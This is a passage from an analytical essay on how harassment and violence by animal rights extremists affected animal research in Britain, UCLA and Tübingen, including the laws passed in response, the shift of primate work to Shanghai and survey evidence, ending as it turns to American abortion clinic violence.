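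But the rise after 2001 came mainly from genetically modified animals, so it does not show that laboratories did more experiments. When a laboratory breeds a mouse with an altered gene, the birth counts as a procedure even if nobody ever experiments on the mouse. In 2025 such breeding accounted for 1.22 million procedures, or 48 per cent of the total. About 85 per cent of that breeding maintained lines of animals that laboratories already had.

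The total is also nearly useless for detecting the losses that campaigners most wanted to cause. They concentrated on dogs, cats and primates, which make up a tiny part of the count. Laboratories carried out 2,236 procedures on primates in 2025. Halving that number would have reduced the national total by about 0.04 per cent, far less than it changes in an ordinary year. The abandonment of the Cambridge centre might have been a serious loss to neuroscience without visibly changing the total.

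### The recent decline

The total fell by about 100,000 in 2025, and one kind of test accounts for roughly half of the drop. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that the number of mice used to check the potency of batches of medical and other products fell from 52,213 to 412. Hobson writes for Understanding Animal Research, an organisation that defends animal experiments. Its head of policy, Chris Magee, said that new technology and work moving overseas could both affect the figures, and that the organisation would try to find out which factors were responsible. If the tests have moved abroad, this is large-scale displacement, though nothing suggests that threats caused it.

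Procedures on dogs rose by 9 per cent in the same year and those on primates by 15 per cent, so the decline did not extend to the species that attract the most protest. Funding also affects the count. The Royal Society of Biology's *2024 national statistics on the use of animals in science released* (2025) mentions shifting research priorities alongside progress in replacing animals. A largely public body has funded work on alternatives since 2004, and drug companies have long been replacing some animal tests with experiments on cells and tissues.

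Britain also banned animal testing of tobacco products in 1997, cosmetics in 1998 and household products in 2010. A national ban prevents a rival British laboratory from taking over the work, although a foreign one still can. The European Union addressed that problem for cosmetics in 2013 by banning the sale of products tested on animals, so manufacturers gained nothing in that market by testing abroad.

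The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to work towards phasing out animal testing. ResponseSource's *Stagnation persists in snail-paced government response to animals used in GB testing*, a campaigners' press release, complained that procedures fell by only 1 per cent in 2024. The figure is correct, but Labour took office in July and could hardly have changed that year's experiments much.

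### The drug companies' ultimatum

By early 2004 activists were frequently visiting the homes of drug company employees, and the police recorded up to 50 visits in March alone. Many of the targets worked for Japanese companies that were customers of Huntingdon. Mills reports that the chief executives of the major drug companies, with the Japanese ones prominent among them, told the chancellor, Gordon Brown, that they would recommend no further investment in British research while extremists went unchecked.

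A police assessment based on trade department figures put the cost of replacing the industry's investment at £18.5 billion. That figure assumed that the whole industry would leave, which was never likely, and the companies had good reason to appear willing to go. But ministers took the threat seriously. In this case, the possibility of research moving abroad helped to protect it, because the government, which had tolerated attacks on a guinea pig farm, would not risk losing the industry.

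The larger companies also defended themselves in court. Seven of the Japanese organisations obtained injunctions in 2004 under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*. A judge can grant such an injunction on the balance of probabilities, the lower standard of proof used in civil cases, and can apply it to unnamed protesters, but breaking it is a crime. Mills reports that Huntingdon's injunction cut the annual cost of policing protests against the company in Cambridgeshire from millions of pounds to thousands.

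The attacks then moved to easier targets. In February 2004 all 19 home visits that involved criminal damage were to employees of three Japanese drug companies. In September there were 13 such visits, to employees of seven unrelated companies. Mills thinks the campaign turned to small suppliers partly because they couldn't afford injunctions. The timing fits his explanation, though the counts are small and come from a single year. In December SHAC announced that 100 suppliers had dropped Huntingdon since January.

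The government strengthened the national policing of what it called "domestic extremism". One new unit advised local forces and businesses and collected records of incidents, while a team of detectives supported investigations. Five police forces in south-east England jointly pursued SHAC's leaders, at a cost of about £4 million.

### A law against secondary targeting

In April 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect animal research. Section 145 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* applies to a person who tries to make one company end, break or refuse a contract with another. The person must intend to harm an animal research organisation, and must commit or threaten either a crime or a tort that causes the first company loss. A tort is a civil wrong, such as trespass or libel, for which the victim can normally claim damages. If protesters occupy a caterer's office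 until it agrees to stop supplying a laboratory, they can be imprisoned under section 145, whereas previously the trespass might have led only to a lawsuit.

Section 146 covers threats to people because of their connection with animal research, including employees, students, landlords, investors, customers, suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers, as well as relatives and friends. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years under section 147, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Section 148 defines the protected organisations as those with licensed premises or licensed staff. Section 149 lets a minister extend the protection to other kinds of organisation that have suffered a similar series of attacks.

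A polite letter asking a bank to drop a client is still lawful, because it is neither a crime nor a tort. The Act also exempts conduct that would be wrongful only because it persuades someone to break a contract. Even so, Newton's *Off balance*, a lawyer's critique, objected that section 145 turned minor offences into serious ones and gave animal research disproportionate protection. It is hard to see why trespass against a laboratory's supplier should be a graver offence than trespass against an abortion clinic's supplier. Section 149 could remove that difference, but only after a series of attacks on the clinic's suppliers.

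### What happened to the attacks

Mills's thesis has the fullest figures on what followed. He had been a police officer for more than thirty years and worked in a national police unit during the period he studied, which gave him access to its incident database and senior people. He sent questionnaires to specialist officers and received 54 replies, a response rate of 45 per cent. He also interviewed three heads of the national units and two security managers from companies that activists had targeted, but no activists.

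Crimes connected with animal research fell from 87 in the last quarter of 2006 to 10 in the first quarter of 2010. Home visits fell from more than 145 in 2006 to fewer than five in 2010. The database can't show how much had changed by 2006, because until then police officers often failed to recognise or report an attack as part of a campaign. If someone damaged a car, for instance, the officer might not ask where its owner worked. But better reporting should have pushed the later figures up, so the fall after 2006 was probably real.

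A police officer has an interest in finding that policing worked, but people outside the police noticed the same change. In 2007 Simon Festing of the Research Defence Society described a sudden and marked decline in attacks on individual researchers. By 2014 Holder said there had been no recorded violence for several years. It is less certain how much of the decline the police caused. They arrested SHAC's leaders in May 2007, but by then the injunctions were in force and the 2004 grave robbery had turned many people against the movement.

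Mills also concludes that success against extremists in Britain pushed them towards softer targets in Europe. One of the security managers told him that a colleague in France had heard from French police of a significant increase after the May 2007 arrests. In May 2009 attackers set fire to property belonging to drug companies or their executives in France, Germany and Switzerland. Investigators had found that some of SHAC's organisers travelled to Europe and committed crimes there.

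This evidence suggests that some attacks moved abroad, but nobody can calculate how many without European figures from before the arrests. The French report reached Mills third-hand. His regional comparison covers a single year, relies on incidents that activists claimed on a website, and appears to include Britain in Western Europe's total of 326. France, Germany and the Netherlands also had their own activists, and SHAC had reason to campaign there whatever the British police did, because many of Huntingdon's customers had offices or executives in those countries.

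### The cost to lawful campaigners

Lawful protest declined along with the crime. Police recorded 872 animal rights demonstrations in 2009 and 542 in 2010, a fall of 38 per cent, and about 97 per cent of those in 2010 involved no crime. Mills believes well-publicised prosecutions frightened peaceful people away. He criticises the police for treating activists and extremists alike, and for putting undercover officers into protest groups. His judgement deserves weight because it reflects badly on his own profession.

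Mills has better evidence that demonstrations fell than he has for why they fell. SHAC's leaders had organised many of the protests, and most of these leaders were now in prison, so some demonstrations probably ended because nobody arranged them. Mills had no interviews with people who had stopped going, which could have shown whether they stayed away out of fear or because nobody was organising protests.

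Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* summarises a study that interviewed SHAC's moderate members and Huntingdon executives. The interviews suggest that the radicals made the campaign more effective against businesses but harmed it elsewhere. Public approval of SHAC declined as the violence increased, which made it easier for the government to act. The police concentrated on organisers who worked openly and had not condemned the attacks.

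Those organisers belonged to the same campaign as the extremists, so their experience can't be generalised to every lawful animal group. One older organisation, the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, could still embarrass a laboratory. In 2013 it released undercover footage from Imperial College London and alleged poor surgery and inadequate pain relief. The college commissioned an independent review of its animal facilities and accepted all 33 recommendations.

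Opinion polls are consistent with some damage to the moderates during the violent years, though they prove little. Between 2010 and 2012, after the attacks had mostly stopped, support for animal experiments in medical research fell from 76 to 66 per cent. People may have found it easier to oppose the experiments once doing so no longer suggested sympathy with bombers. They may equally have heard too little from scientists, which was the science community's explanation.

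### Protest law in 2026

The most recent change affects peaceful and violent protesters alike. The Public Order Act 2023 made it an offence to interfere with key national infrastructure, such as railways, airports and power stations. On 12 February 2026 the government extended the offence to cover the life sciences in England and Wales. Magee and Newbrook (2026), in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, explain that the life sciences here include drug research, the manufacture of medicines and any facility used under an animal research licence. The maximum penalty is 12 months in prison.

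The minister who proposed the change told a parliamentary committee that recent protests had threatened Britain's ability to produce vaccines and had disrupted supply chains (Hansard, 2025). Magee and Newbrook, writing for Understanding Animal Research, add that older laws did not cover some tactics. They cite an online campaign that led the Pirbright Institute, an animal health laboratory, to suspend some of its operations. The campaigners believed that Pirbright was involved in mind control through 5G phone signals. Magee and Newbrook insist that peaceful protest remains lawful.

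The new offence carries a lower maximum sentence than section 145 but is easier to commit. A prosecutor must show deliberate or reckless interference, but need not show that a protester intended to harm a laboratory or committed a separate crime or tort. Police have arrested two protesters outside MBR Acres under the new provision, according to Bates Wells, a law firm that represents opponents of the change.

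Lawful groups say they no longer know what they are allowed to do. Naturewatch Foundation's *How we move forward without being silenced* warned that a call to boycott a dog breeder's suppliers might now be a crime, and admitted that the charity could only guess. Cruelty Free International's *New law is draconian and unlawful* objected that animal research is not critical infrastructure in any reasonable sense. The charities may be reading the law too broadly, but an organisation that can't afford a prosecution may drop a boycott before any court decides whether it is legal, so the law could have a chilling effect on critics of animal research.

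The High Court has agreed to hear two challenges. Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations* describes one by the charity Animal Aid, which argues that Parliament meant the list for services essential to national life. It also complains that the government consulted the industry but no animal rights groups. Lawyers for Animals and a campaigner against MBR Acres brought the other challenge, which the court called arguable and a matter of public interest.

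### From secrecy to openness

British scientists first responded to the violence by hiding their work. After the bombings of the 1980s and early 1990s, universities routinely refused to confirm that they kept laboratory animals and left animals out of press releases about medical advances. Charities that raised money from the public kept quiet about the animal experiments they paid for. Colin Blakemore, an Oxford neuroscientist whom extremists targeted for more than a decade, was almost alone in defending the work in public.

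Secrecy may have protected individuals, but it also left the research without defenders. After ferry companies and airlines refused to carry research animals in 2012, the science minister, David Willetts, asked them to explain themselves. They replied that most people opposed animal research and that scientists weren't defending it. They were wrong about public opinion, since a poll that year found that 85 per cent accepted the use of animals in research, but their complaint about scientists had more merit.

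About 40 organisations pledged in October 2012 to be more open about animal research. This led in 2014 to the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, whose signatories undertake to acknowledge their animal work, answer questions about it and explain why they do it. Some organisations hesitated, with small charities worried about the effort and universities about the safety of letting visitors in. Wendy Jarrett, the chief executive of Understanding Animal Research, recalled that a decade earlier it had taken her six months to get the BBC into one animal facility, even after offering it full control of the footage. By 2014 she could arrange a visit fairly quickly, and none of the scientists who had spoken publicly in recent years had become a target.

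More than 130 organisations have now signed. The ten that carry out the most procedures, including the University of Cambridge, publish their own figures. Together they carried out 1,347,667 procedures in 2025, or 53 per cent of the national total. Openness followed the decline in violence, so openness can't have caused it. It may help prevent a return of violence, as some supporters hope, but Britain has never tried openness while attacks were frequent.

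The government has been slower to change than the universities. The 1986 Act that regulates animal experiments forbids officials to disclose information that researchers give them in confidence, and the Home Office treats almost everything in a licence application as confidential. The campaigns of the 2000s did not create that rule, which predates SHAC, but it has remained in force long after the period of greatest danger. Gibson, who writes for Cruelty Free International, describes a challenge by the group in *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful* (2026). The group wanted to know why the Home Office had quietly begun to license cosmetics tests again in 2019, and the department refused to release its assessments of the tests' harms and benefits.

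In August 2026 a three-judge panel ruled that this refusal breached the group's right to information under European human rights law. Gibson points out that other exemptions already protect researchers' safety and legitimate confidences, and the Home Office had accepted 12 years earlier that it could not justify the rule in its present form. The tribunal had limited power to remedy the breach, and the group expects the case to go to the Court of Appeal.

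## Two primate researchers who stopped: Los Angeles and Tübingen

National counts of animal experiments are too coarse to show what happens when one scientist stops experimenting on monkeys. Two neuroscientists did so after activists targeted them. Dario Ringach of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) stopped in 2006, stayed at the university and later turned to mice. Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, announced in 2015 that he would switch to rodents. In 2020 he said he would move his programme to Shanghai, where he now directs a centre for primate research.

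### "You win"

Ringach used macaque monkeys to study how the brain processes images. In August 2006 he sent the Animal Liberation Front an e-mail titled "You win", promising to stop experimenting on animals. Erlandson (2006), in *Researcher vows to stop using animals*, reported that Ringach gave no specific reason but asked activists to leave his family alone. A university spokeswoman said that activists had been harassing him and visiting his neighbours for a couple of years, and that he had small children.

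Ringach later said that 30 to 40 masked people would surround his house late at night and threaten to burn it down (University of Wisconsin-Madison, *Animal rights target talks about the ethics of animal research*). In June 2006 someone left a firebomb meant for his colleague Lynn Fairbanks at her neighbour's house by mistake. It did not go off. Ringach quit less than two months later.

Three years later, he told *Nature* that he had stopped because he was worried about his family (Monastersky, 2009, *The once-quiet scientist*). He also said that in 2006 he and "a handful of investigators" had faced the activists alone. Thirteen members of UCLA's neurobiology department had made the same complaint that year in a letter to the student newspaper (Daily Bruin, 2006, *Discuss, don't threaten, research*). They called the campus apathetic and the university's response inadequate. The university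 had issued a press release and provided some security for his family.

The campaign ended Ringach's work with monkeys, but he is still a professor at UCLA and still studies vision. His laboratory now records from neurons and images the visual cortex in mice. His colleagues had hoped the macaque research would help develop visual prostheses, and mice may be a poor substitute for that purpose.

Other scientists went on studying vision in macaques. Logothetis's group in Tübingen published detailed scans of the macaque visual cortex in 2007. But nobody has established whether another laboratory did the experiments Ringach would have done, so we can't calculate how much of his lost work other laboratories made up for.

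### The attacks after he quit

Ringach's decision did not protect his colleagues. A timeline in the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA professor stands up to violent animal rights activists* (2009) lists six further attacks connected with UCLA between June 2007 and March 2009, on researchers' homes and cars and on a university van. In one, the attackers again chose the wrong house. In August 2008 there were also attacks on two scientists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one of whom had to escape from his home with his wife and two young children.

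California had 21 of the country's 36 incidents in 2008, compared with four or five in the previous two years. The Christian Science Monitor reported these figures in *Animal-rights activists get personal in wave of California attacks*, citing the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which supports animal research.

His surrender may have encouraged the activists. They had seen a scientist give in, and UCLA still had other laboratories that used monkeys. Some observers instead blamed the rise on the new federal law against animal enterprise terrorism, which Congress passed three months after Ringach's e-mail. The two events were so close together that we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

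The University of California responded mainly by tightening security, spending several million dollars to protect researchers' homes, classrooms and offices. UCLA obtained court orders that kept some activists away from the homes. The university, the city and federal agencies offered rewards totalling $445,000 for information about five of the attacks. In 2008, California passed a law against publishing researchers' personal details to encourage violence against them. The lobbyist Frankie Trull pointed out that secrecy is difficult for public universities because they have to be open about how they spend research money.

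### Jentsch and the counter-campaign

In March 2009 arsonists destroyed the car of David Jentsch, a UCLA neuroscientist who used vervet monkeys to study schizophrenia and drug addiction. He had received no threats beforehand. An anonymous message afterwards warned that the attackers would return and do worse.

Jentsch responded by founding UCLA Pro-Test, named after the student group at Oxford. Scientists had usually advised one another to keep quiet, because a reply might give the attackers credibility. Jentsch thought this advice made little sense if "they are coming to burn your car anyway". UCLA's chancellor welcomed the new group, and Tom Holder, one of the organisers of the Oxford rally, came to speak.

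More than 400 people joined the group's march in April, while about 40 opponents of animal research demonstrated nearby. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists, supporters rally at UCLA for animal research* reported that some marchers would not give their names, including a psychology professor who said, "I have children." That week prosecutors announced indictments of two people for allegedly harassing UCLA researchers, but they had charged nobody with the arsons.

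The march didn't make Jentsch safer, at least at first. He soon faced daily harassment, including menacing e-mails and packages, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Animal Rights Activist* (2011), and a group in Florida made him its main target. Leading a public defence of research can reassure colleagues while drawing more attention to the leader.

*Understanding addiction* (2014), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, reported that five years of harassment had not persuaded him to abandon his research. He has since moved to Binghamton University in New York State, where he still studies addiction. Without evidence that activists caused the move, it should not count as displacement.

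Jentsch and Ringach worked at the same university on the same kind of animal, and both faced serious intimidation, but only Ringach stopped. By 2009 UCLA was doing more to protect its scientists, as Ringach himself said, and Jentsch had an active group of supporters within weeks of the attack on him. But Ringach also had young children and had endured visits to his home for years before he gave up, whereas the attack on Jentsch came without warning. Two people are too few to show that institutional support made the difference, though both men thought it important.

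Part of Jentsch's work would also have been hard to stop by frightening people in Los Angeles, because he worked with a colony of more than 450 monkeys at a North Carolina facility that UCLA shared with Wake Forest University. He kept about two dozen monkeys at UCLA itself.

### Ringach returns to the argument

Ringach kept quiet for three years after his e-mail. In September 2009 he and Jentsch published a commentary in the *Journal of Neuroscience* that urged scientists to defend animal research in public. He told *Nature* he had decided to speak because he feared that someone would soon kill a scientist. The activists had closed one monkey laboratory, but the attacks on other researchers led him to oppose them publicly.

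The two men were willing to debate people who rejected violence. In 2010 they organised a public discussion at UCLA with an opposing student group, Bruins for Animals, according to Speaking of Research's *what would you do* (2014). So the attacks did not keep lawful critics from being heard on that campus, and may have helped start a discussion that scientists had previously avoided.

Some of those critics thought the violence hurt their cause. Martin Stephens of the Humane Society of the United States said that it "creates martyrs" of researchers and distracts people from what the researchers do to animals. Opinion polls offer little support for this view, since public support for animal research was weakening while its most violent opponents were active. Ringach cited a Pew Research Center survey in which only 52 per cent of Americans supported the use of animals in research, and said the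 figure had been falling for years. He attributed the decline mainly to lawful groups, including Stephens's own, which had exposed failures in the food industry, and to celebrities. A poll can't show whether the lawful groups would have gained still more without the violence.

### The film from Tübingen

Logothetis had directed his department since 1996. He pioneered a method of scanning a monkey's brain while electrodes record its activity, which helped show what brain scans measure. In 2014 a German animal rights group, SOKO Tierschutz, placed an infiltrator in his laboratory as an animal caretaker. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* says that the infiltrator secretly filmed about 100 hours of work over six months.

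German television broadcast some of the film that September. It showed monkeys with implants in their skulls, and one that vomited, apparently because inserting electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people demonstrated outside the laboratory. Logothetis and his family received death threats.

The Max Planck Society (2015), which runs the institute, said in a statement that the activists had edited the film's images selectively and had probably manipulated some of the animals themselves. It also announced that Logothetis would finish the primate experiments for which he already had approval, and then work only with rodents.

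Logothetis gave the abuse and the lack of support as his reasons. In a letter to scientists who had backed him, quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientist abandons research due to protests and lack of support*, he described a "never-ending stream of abuse" against himself and his co-workers. He also complained that scientific organisations had encouraged the activists by reacting so slowly. Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) reports that the Society took almost a week to defend him after the film appeared, and by then most of the news coverage was over.

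Logothetis did have support elsewhere. In *This must not set a precedent*, Stratmann (2015), the president of the Max Planck Society, thanked the mayor of Tübingen and the state government for their backing and reported that more than 4,000 researchers had signed a declaration of solidarity. But they signed it after Logothetis had announced his decision. At UCLA, too, Ringach's colleagues published their letter only after he had quit.

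Stratmann also wrote that British activists who specialised in undercover investigations had advised SOKO Tierschutz. This differs from the movement across borders that the police officer Mills described, in which violent activists turned to Europe after arrests in Britain. Undercover filming may be lawful, and the Society later complained that German law protects people who film secretly in the public interest.

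### The dispute with the Max Planck Society

Speaking of Research dates the campaign against Logothetis from 2014 to 2018, so it continued for about three years after he announced that he would give up research on monkeys. In early 2018 prosecutors obtained a penalty order against him and members of his staff for alleged breaches of animal welfare law. Under this German procedure, a court imposes a punishment without a trial unless the accused objects, which Logothetis did.

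The Society asked him to give up responsibility for animal experiments until the case was over. When he refused, it suspended him from supervising or performing such experiments, and he sued. According to a digest of press reports by the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Max Planck scientists said in two letters to the Society's leaders that the Society had ignored the presumption of innocence. The main neuroscience societies of Europe and the United States joined the protest.

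The Max Planck Society (2018) replied that Logothetis alone had decided to stop working with primates, against its advice. It said it had paid for lawyers and security for him and his family, and had successfully taken legal action against some illegal online videos about his department. It was still paying for his research and for new rodent facilities.

The Society gave two reasons for the suspension. First, a court had issued the penalty order instead of taking the milder option of ending the case in return for a payment. Second, the Society itself had found that the department was badly organised. For example, the department had not separated responsibility for the animals' welfare from responsibility for the experiments. This second reason did not depend on whether anyone had committed a crime.

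A court in Tübingen dismissed the case in December 2018, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The dismissal made the suspension look harsh, but it didn't settle whether the department had been well run. The two accounts of the Society's support conflict less than the quarrel suggests. The Society did pay for lawyers and guards, but Logothetis complained in 2015 that help came too slowly, and in 2018 his supporters objected that the Society was restricting his work before any trial.

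By contrast, Professor Caminiti wrote to *Nature* in 2018 that his university had supported him when he was accused of unethical practice. Institutions can evidently choose how to respond, though an employer that always sides with its scientists may miss real mistreatment of animals.

### What Logothetis built in Shanghai

In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he would move to China with several colleagues and their families. He and Mu-ming Poo, the founding director of Shanghai's Institute of Neuroscience, were the first co-directors of the new International Center for Primate Brain Research, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

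Early plans show that they meant to recreate much of the Tübingen programme. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021) describes five planned scanners, two of them upright machines designed for primate experiments. The centre sought engineers to build electronics and mechanical parts, and expected them to use software that Logothetis's group had developed over two decades.

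By October 2026 the centre had a working upright high-field scanner and a platform for primate research. *科学无国界* ("Science Without Borders"; 郑, 2026), a newspaper interview with Logothetis, described the platform as meeting international standards. Logothetis said he had transferred the core technology from Germany and designed the scanner with engineers from Bruker, a German company he had worked with for 30 years. The scanner can image a brain while electrodes record from inside it, as his equipment in Tübingen could. It is unclear whether the centre now has all five scanners.

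The centre has also attracted people from Europe. The Loop profile *Henry Evrard* lists Evrard, a neuroscientist from Tübingen, as a professor there. In September 2024 the centre held a summer school on primate research for 40 selected applicants. A scientist from Germany's Otto von Guericke University lectured at it, according to the university's *Summer School in Shanghai*. Logothetis was still the director in 2026, and that September he received the Chinese government's highest award for foreign experts.

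His programme was therefore delayed and then displaced. He could not do animal experiments himself for much of 2018, and in July 2021 he was still packing up his laboratory in Tübingen, so his work with monkeys probably stopped for at least three years. The offset for his own programme now looks high, although some work must have been lost. The Society said that his decision to stop had also affected junior scientists in his department, and they cannot all have followed him to Shanghai.

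The campaigners wanted to spare monkeys. If nearly all the work moved, they succeeded only if the monkeys in Shanghai suffer less than those in Tübingen did, or if the delay permanently prevented some experiments. Allyson Bennett, a psychologist who defends animal research, worries that intimidation drives such work to countries with weaker oversight. Assessing that worry here would require a comparison of the animals' treatment at the two sites, not just a newspaper's remark that the Shanghai platform meets international standards.

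### Did activists drive him abroad?

People on both sides have attributed Logothetis's move to China to public pressure. The University of Tübingen said in 2015 that militant activists had forced him to give up primates. Toliver, a campaigner, wrote in *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, an article for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), that Logothetis was going there to "dodge public scrutiny". Speaking of Research mostly blamed the Max Planck Society.

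The threats and abuse are a good explanation for why he gave up research on monkeys in 2015. He said so himself, and even the Society, which disagreed with much of his account, called the threats "unacceptable". They are a weaker explanation for why he left Germany, because he stayed for more than five years after announcing that he would stop.

In the meantime he had faced a criminal case and had sued his employer. He might well have stayed in Tübingen and kept working with rodents if neither had happened. But the dispute does not seem wholly independent of the campaign, because it concerned the treatment of animals in the laboratory that SOKO Tierschutz had filmed. As at Huntingdon, an undercover film did damage that threats alone might not have done, because evidence of cruelty can lead a prosecutor to act against the laboratory rather than against the people threatening it.

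German licensing rules seem to have been a smaller obstacle for Logothetis than the suspension. He had approval for the primate experiments he was finishing in 2015, and the Society said it would continue to use primates where necessary. Research on monkeys also continued at the German Primate Center in Göttingen. In Mausblick's *Ostasiatische Experimente* (2016), an expert named Kaup said the number of animals there and in German drug studies was fairly stable.

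China's investment matters more. Logothetis told a Chinese science newspaper that he had watched brain science progress quickly in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Yunnan, while basic research became harder in Europe and America. He had just received a Chinese award, so he had reason to stress China's attractions over his quarrels in Germany. But the attractions were real, since Shanghai offered him a new centre and a longer career. He may have been nearing retirement, as he had taken his second degree in 1980 and had directed his department for 25 years.

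Ringach and Logothetis both gave up monkeys because of threats and turned to rodents. Only Logothetis received an offer of a new primate centre in another country, and only he went back to monkeys. The campaign and the dispute made him willing to leave Germany, but his monkey research resumed because of China's investment.

### China's own programme

China was expanding its primate research before SOKO Tierschutz filmed anything in Tübingen. The Shanghai institute had opened a primate facility in 2009. In a talk advertised by The Brain Forum (2016), Poo argued that China's large supply of macaques would help it study brain diseases and higher mental functions. By 2021 several Chinese and Japanese laboratories kept lines of genetically modified monkeys, and no American or European laboratory did, according to The Economist. One Shanghai institute had bought 3,000 brain probes of a new kind.

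The Economist attributes most of the growth in East Asia to domestic programmes, not to foreigners who moved there. Harassment in Europe can therefore explain only a small part of it. But some displacement would be hard to see. Kaup said it was undisputed that primate research was shifting to Asia, but that it was difficult to prove where and how. He mentioned a large German drug company that had recently run big monkey studies in China. An anonymous European researcher had told *Nature* that many colleagues were building connections there and keeping quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. Such secrecy would be a response to stigma, even among scientists whom nobody had threatened.

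China has also made primate research harder in other countries. Most of the monkeys used in America came from Chinese farms until February 2020, when China banned the export of wild animals at the start of the pandemic, with exceptions for research that needed government approval. Shortages followed in America, and even Chinese laboratories struggled to get enough monkeys. Stefan Treue, a neuroscientist at Göttingen, said that China had decided to treat monkeys as a strategic resource. The export ban, rather than activists, may therefore explain why a laboratory lost monkeys in these years.

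The Star's *Leading US brain scientist Doris Tsao joins Chinese university* (2026) reports that Tsao, an expert on visual perception, is leaving the University of California, Berkeley, to set up a laboratory at a research hub that will open in 2028. Unless there is evidence that activists influenced her, her move should be counted as part of China's recruitment of foreign scientists rather than as displacement by a campaign.

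### How common were such changes?

Ringach and Logothetis became famous because they gave up, so their cases can't show how often harassment makes scientists change course. *Nature*'s 2011 poll, mentioned in the first section, gives a rough idea. The magazine e-mailed about 20,000 biologists that January and sent a second invitation nine days later. It promised anonymity and offered a chance to win £100 in vouchers. When the poll closed two weeks after the first e-mail, 980 people had answered.

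Faunalytics has republished the full tables, which show that 689 respondents experimented on animals. These scientists were asked whether activists had ever negatively affected them or anyone they knew. Those who said yes were then asked whether they had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result.

| Region | Scientists using animals | They or an acquaintance affected | Changed their research |
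|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 179 | 54 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 12 | 1 |
| Other Europe | 216 | 57 | 9 |
| Rest of the world | 258 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 689 | 169 | 26 |

The 15 per cent who changed their research were thus 26 people, or 3.8 per cent of the respondents who used animals. Among respondents who did not use animals, 59 said that activists had affected them or someone they knew, and five of those 59 said it had influenced the research they chose.

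Of the 689 animal researchers, 107 had at some time felt misgivings about the role of animals in their work, and 54 of these had changed their research as a result, twice as many as had changed it because of activists. The two groups may overlap, since a campaign can cause misgivings as well as fear, but the comparison suggests that persuasion may alter more experiments than intimidation does.

Fewer than one in 20 of the biologists who received the e-mail chose to reply. Scientists who had a bad experience with activists may have been more likely to answer, which would make the problem look more common than it was. The poll also missed people who had already left science, which would make it look less common. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have both faults. If nobody who ignored the e-mail had changed their research, about one in 770 of those invited would have done so.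 The poll can't provide a comparable upper limit because it has no information about the 19,000 or so who did not reply.

The question's wording also let a scientist answer yes because of something that had happened to an acquaintance, so dozens of people at UCLA could all have reported the same attack on Ringach or Jentsch. A change of "direction or practice" might mean giving up research on monkeys, as Ringach did, or something much smaller. The question covered a whole career, so the answers can't show whether the problem was getting better or worse.

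Another question did cover recent trends. In the United States, 112 of the 265 respondents thought activity against researchers had increased over the previous five years, and only 19 thought it had decreased. In Britain, 13 of 66 thought it had increased and 25 thought it had decreased. These answers fit the wave of attacks in California and the decline that Mills found in Britain, which is some reason to take the poll seriously despite its faults.

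It still provides very little evidence about people like Ringach and Logothetis, because only 38 of the animal researchers worked with primates. Activists concentrated on primate researchers, so the rate of change among them could have been several times the average, but such a small group would have had little effect on the total.

### Monkeys in American laboratories

American law requires research facilities to report each year how many primates they use. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, adds up the numbers. These totals can't be compared directly with the British figures, which count procedures rather than animals.

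| Fiscal year | Used in research | Held but not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60,433 | 44,375 | 104,808 |
| 2025 | 60,920 | 45,510 | 106,430 |

The figures come from APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2025 and 2026). The number of primates used rose by 0.8 per cent, and the total, which includes those held but not used, rose by 1.5 per cent. Campaigners sometimes give the total as the number used. Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026) said laboratories had reported "using" almost 106,000 primates in 2025, though more than two-fifths were only held, for instance for breeding.

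Two years of data are too few to show a trend, but American laboratories clearly still use monkeys on a large scale, nearly two decades after the worst attacks in California. The Economist described the numbers in America and Europe as flat or falling in the five years before 2021. We can learn little about harassment from either pattern, because Jentsch's two dozen monkeys at UCLA, for example, would be about 0.04 per cent of the animals used in 2025.

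Government policy could have a much larger effect. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* reported that the US government was taking steps to stop using primates in research, and one of the national primate centres has held talks about becoming a sanctuary. Withdrawing federal support would affect laboratories across the country at once, including those activists have never threatened, but it would not apply to laboratories in Shanghai.

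## Violence against American abortion clinics

We can estimate an offset for American abortion clinics, though not for Ringach's experiments, because researchers have surveyed abortion providers since the 1970s and the government registers almost every birth. If a threatened clinic performs fewer abortions, we should see either more abortions at other clinics or more births several months later.

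The attacks began in March 1976 with an arson at a clinic in Oregon, three years after the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. They peaked in 1984, 1992 and 1998. Anti-abortion activists disagreed about violence. Operation Rescue, which began in 1988, organised mass blockades but never formally endorsed violence, while a looser network called the Army of God openly advocated it.

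### How two economists measured the effect

In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2010) studied more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders committed between 1973 and 2003. They left out ordinary picketing because clinics expect it and rarely keep good records of it.

Attacked counties had nearly four times the abortion rate of other counties and almost six times as many women of childbearing age. Attackers chose places with many providers, so a simple comparison would make violence appear to increase the number of providers. Jacobson and Royer instead measured the change in each attacked county after its first attack, then subtracted the change in other counties over the same years. If the abortion rate fell by five in an attacked county and by two elsewhere, they would attribute a fall of three to the attack.

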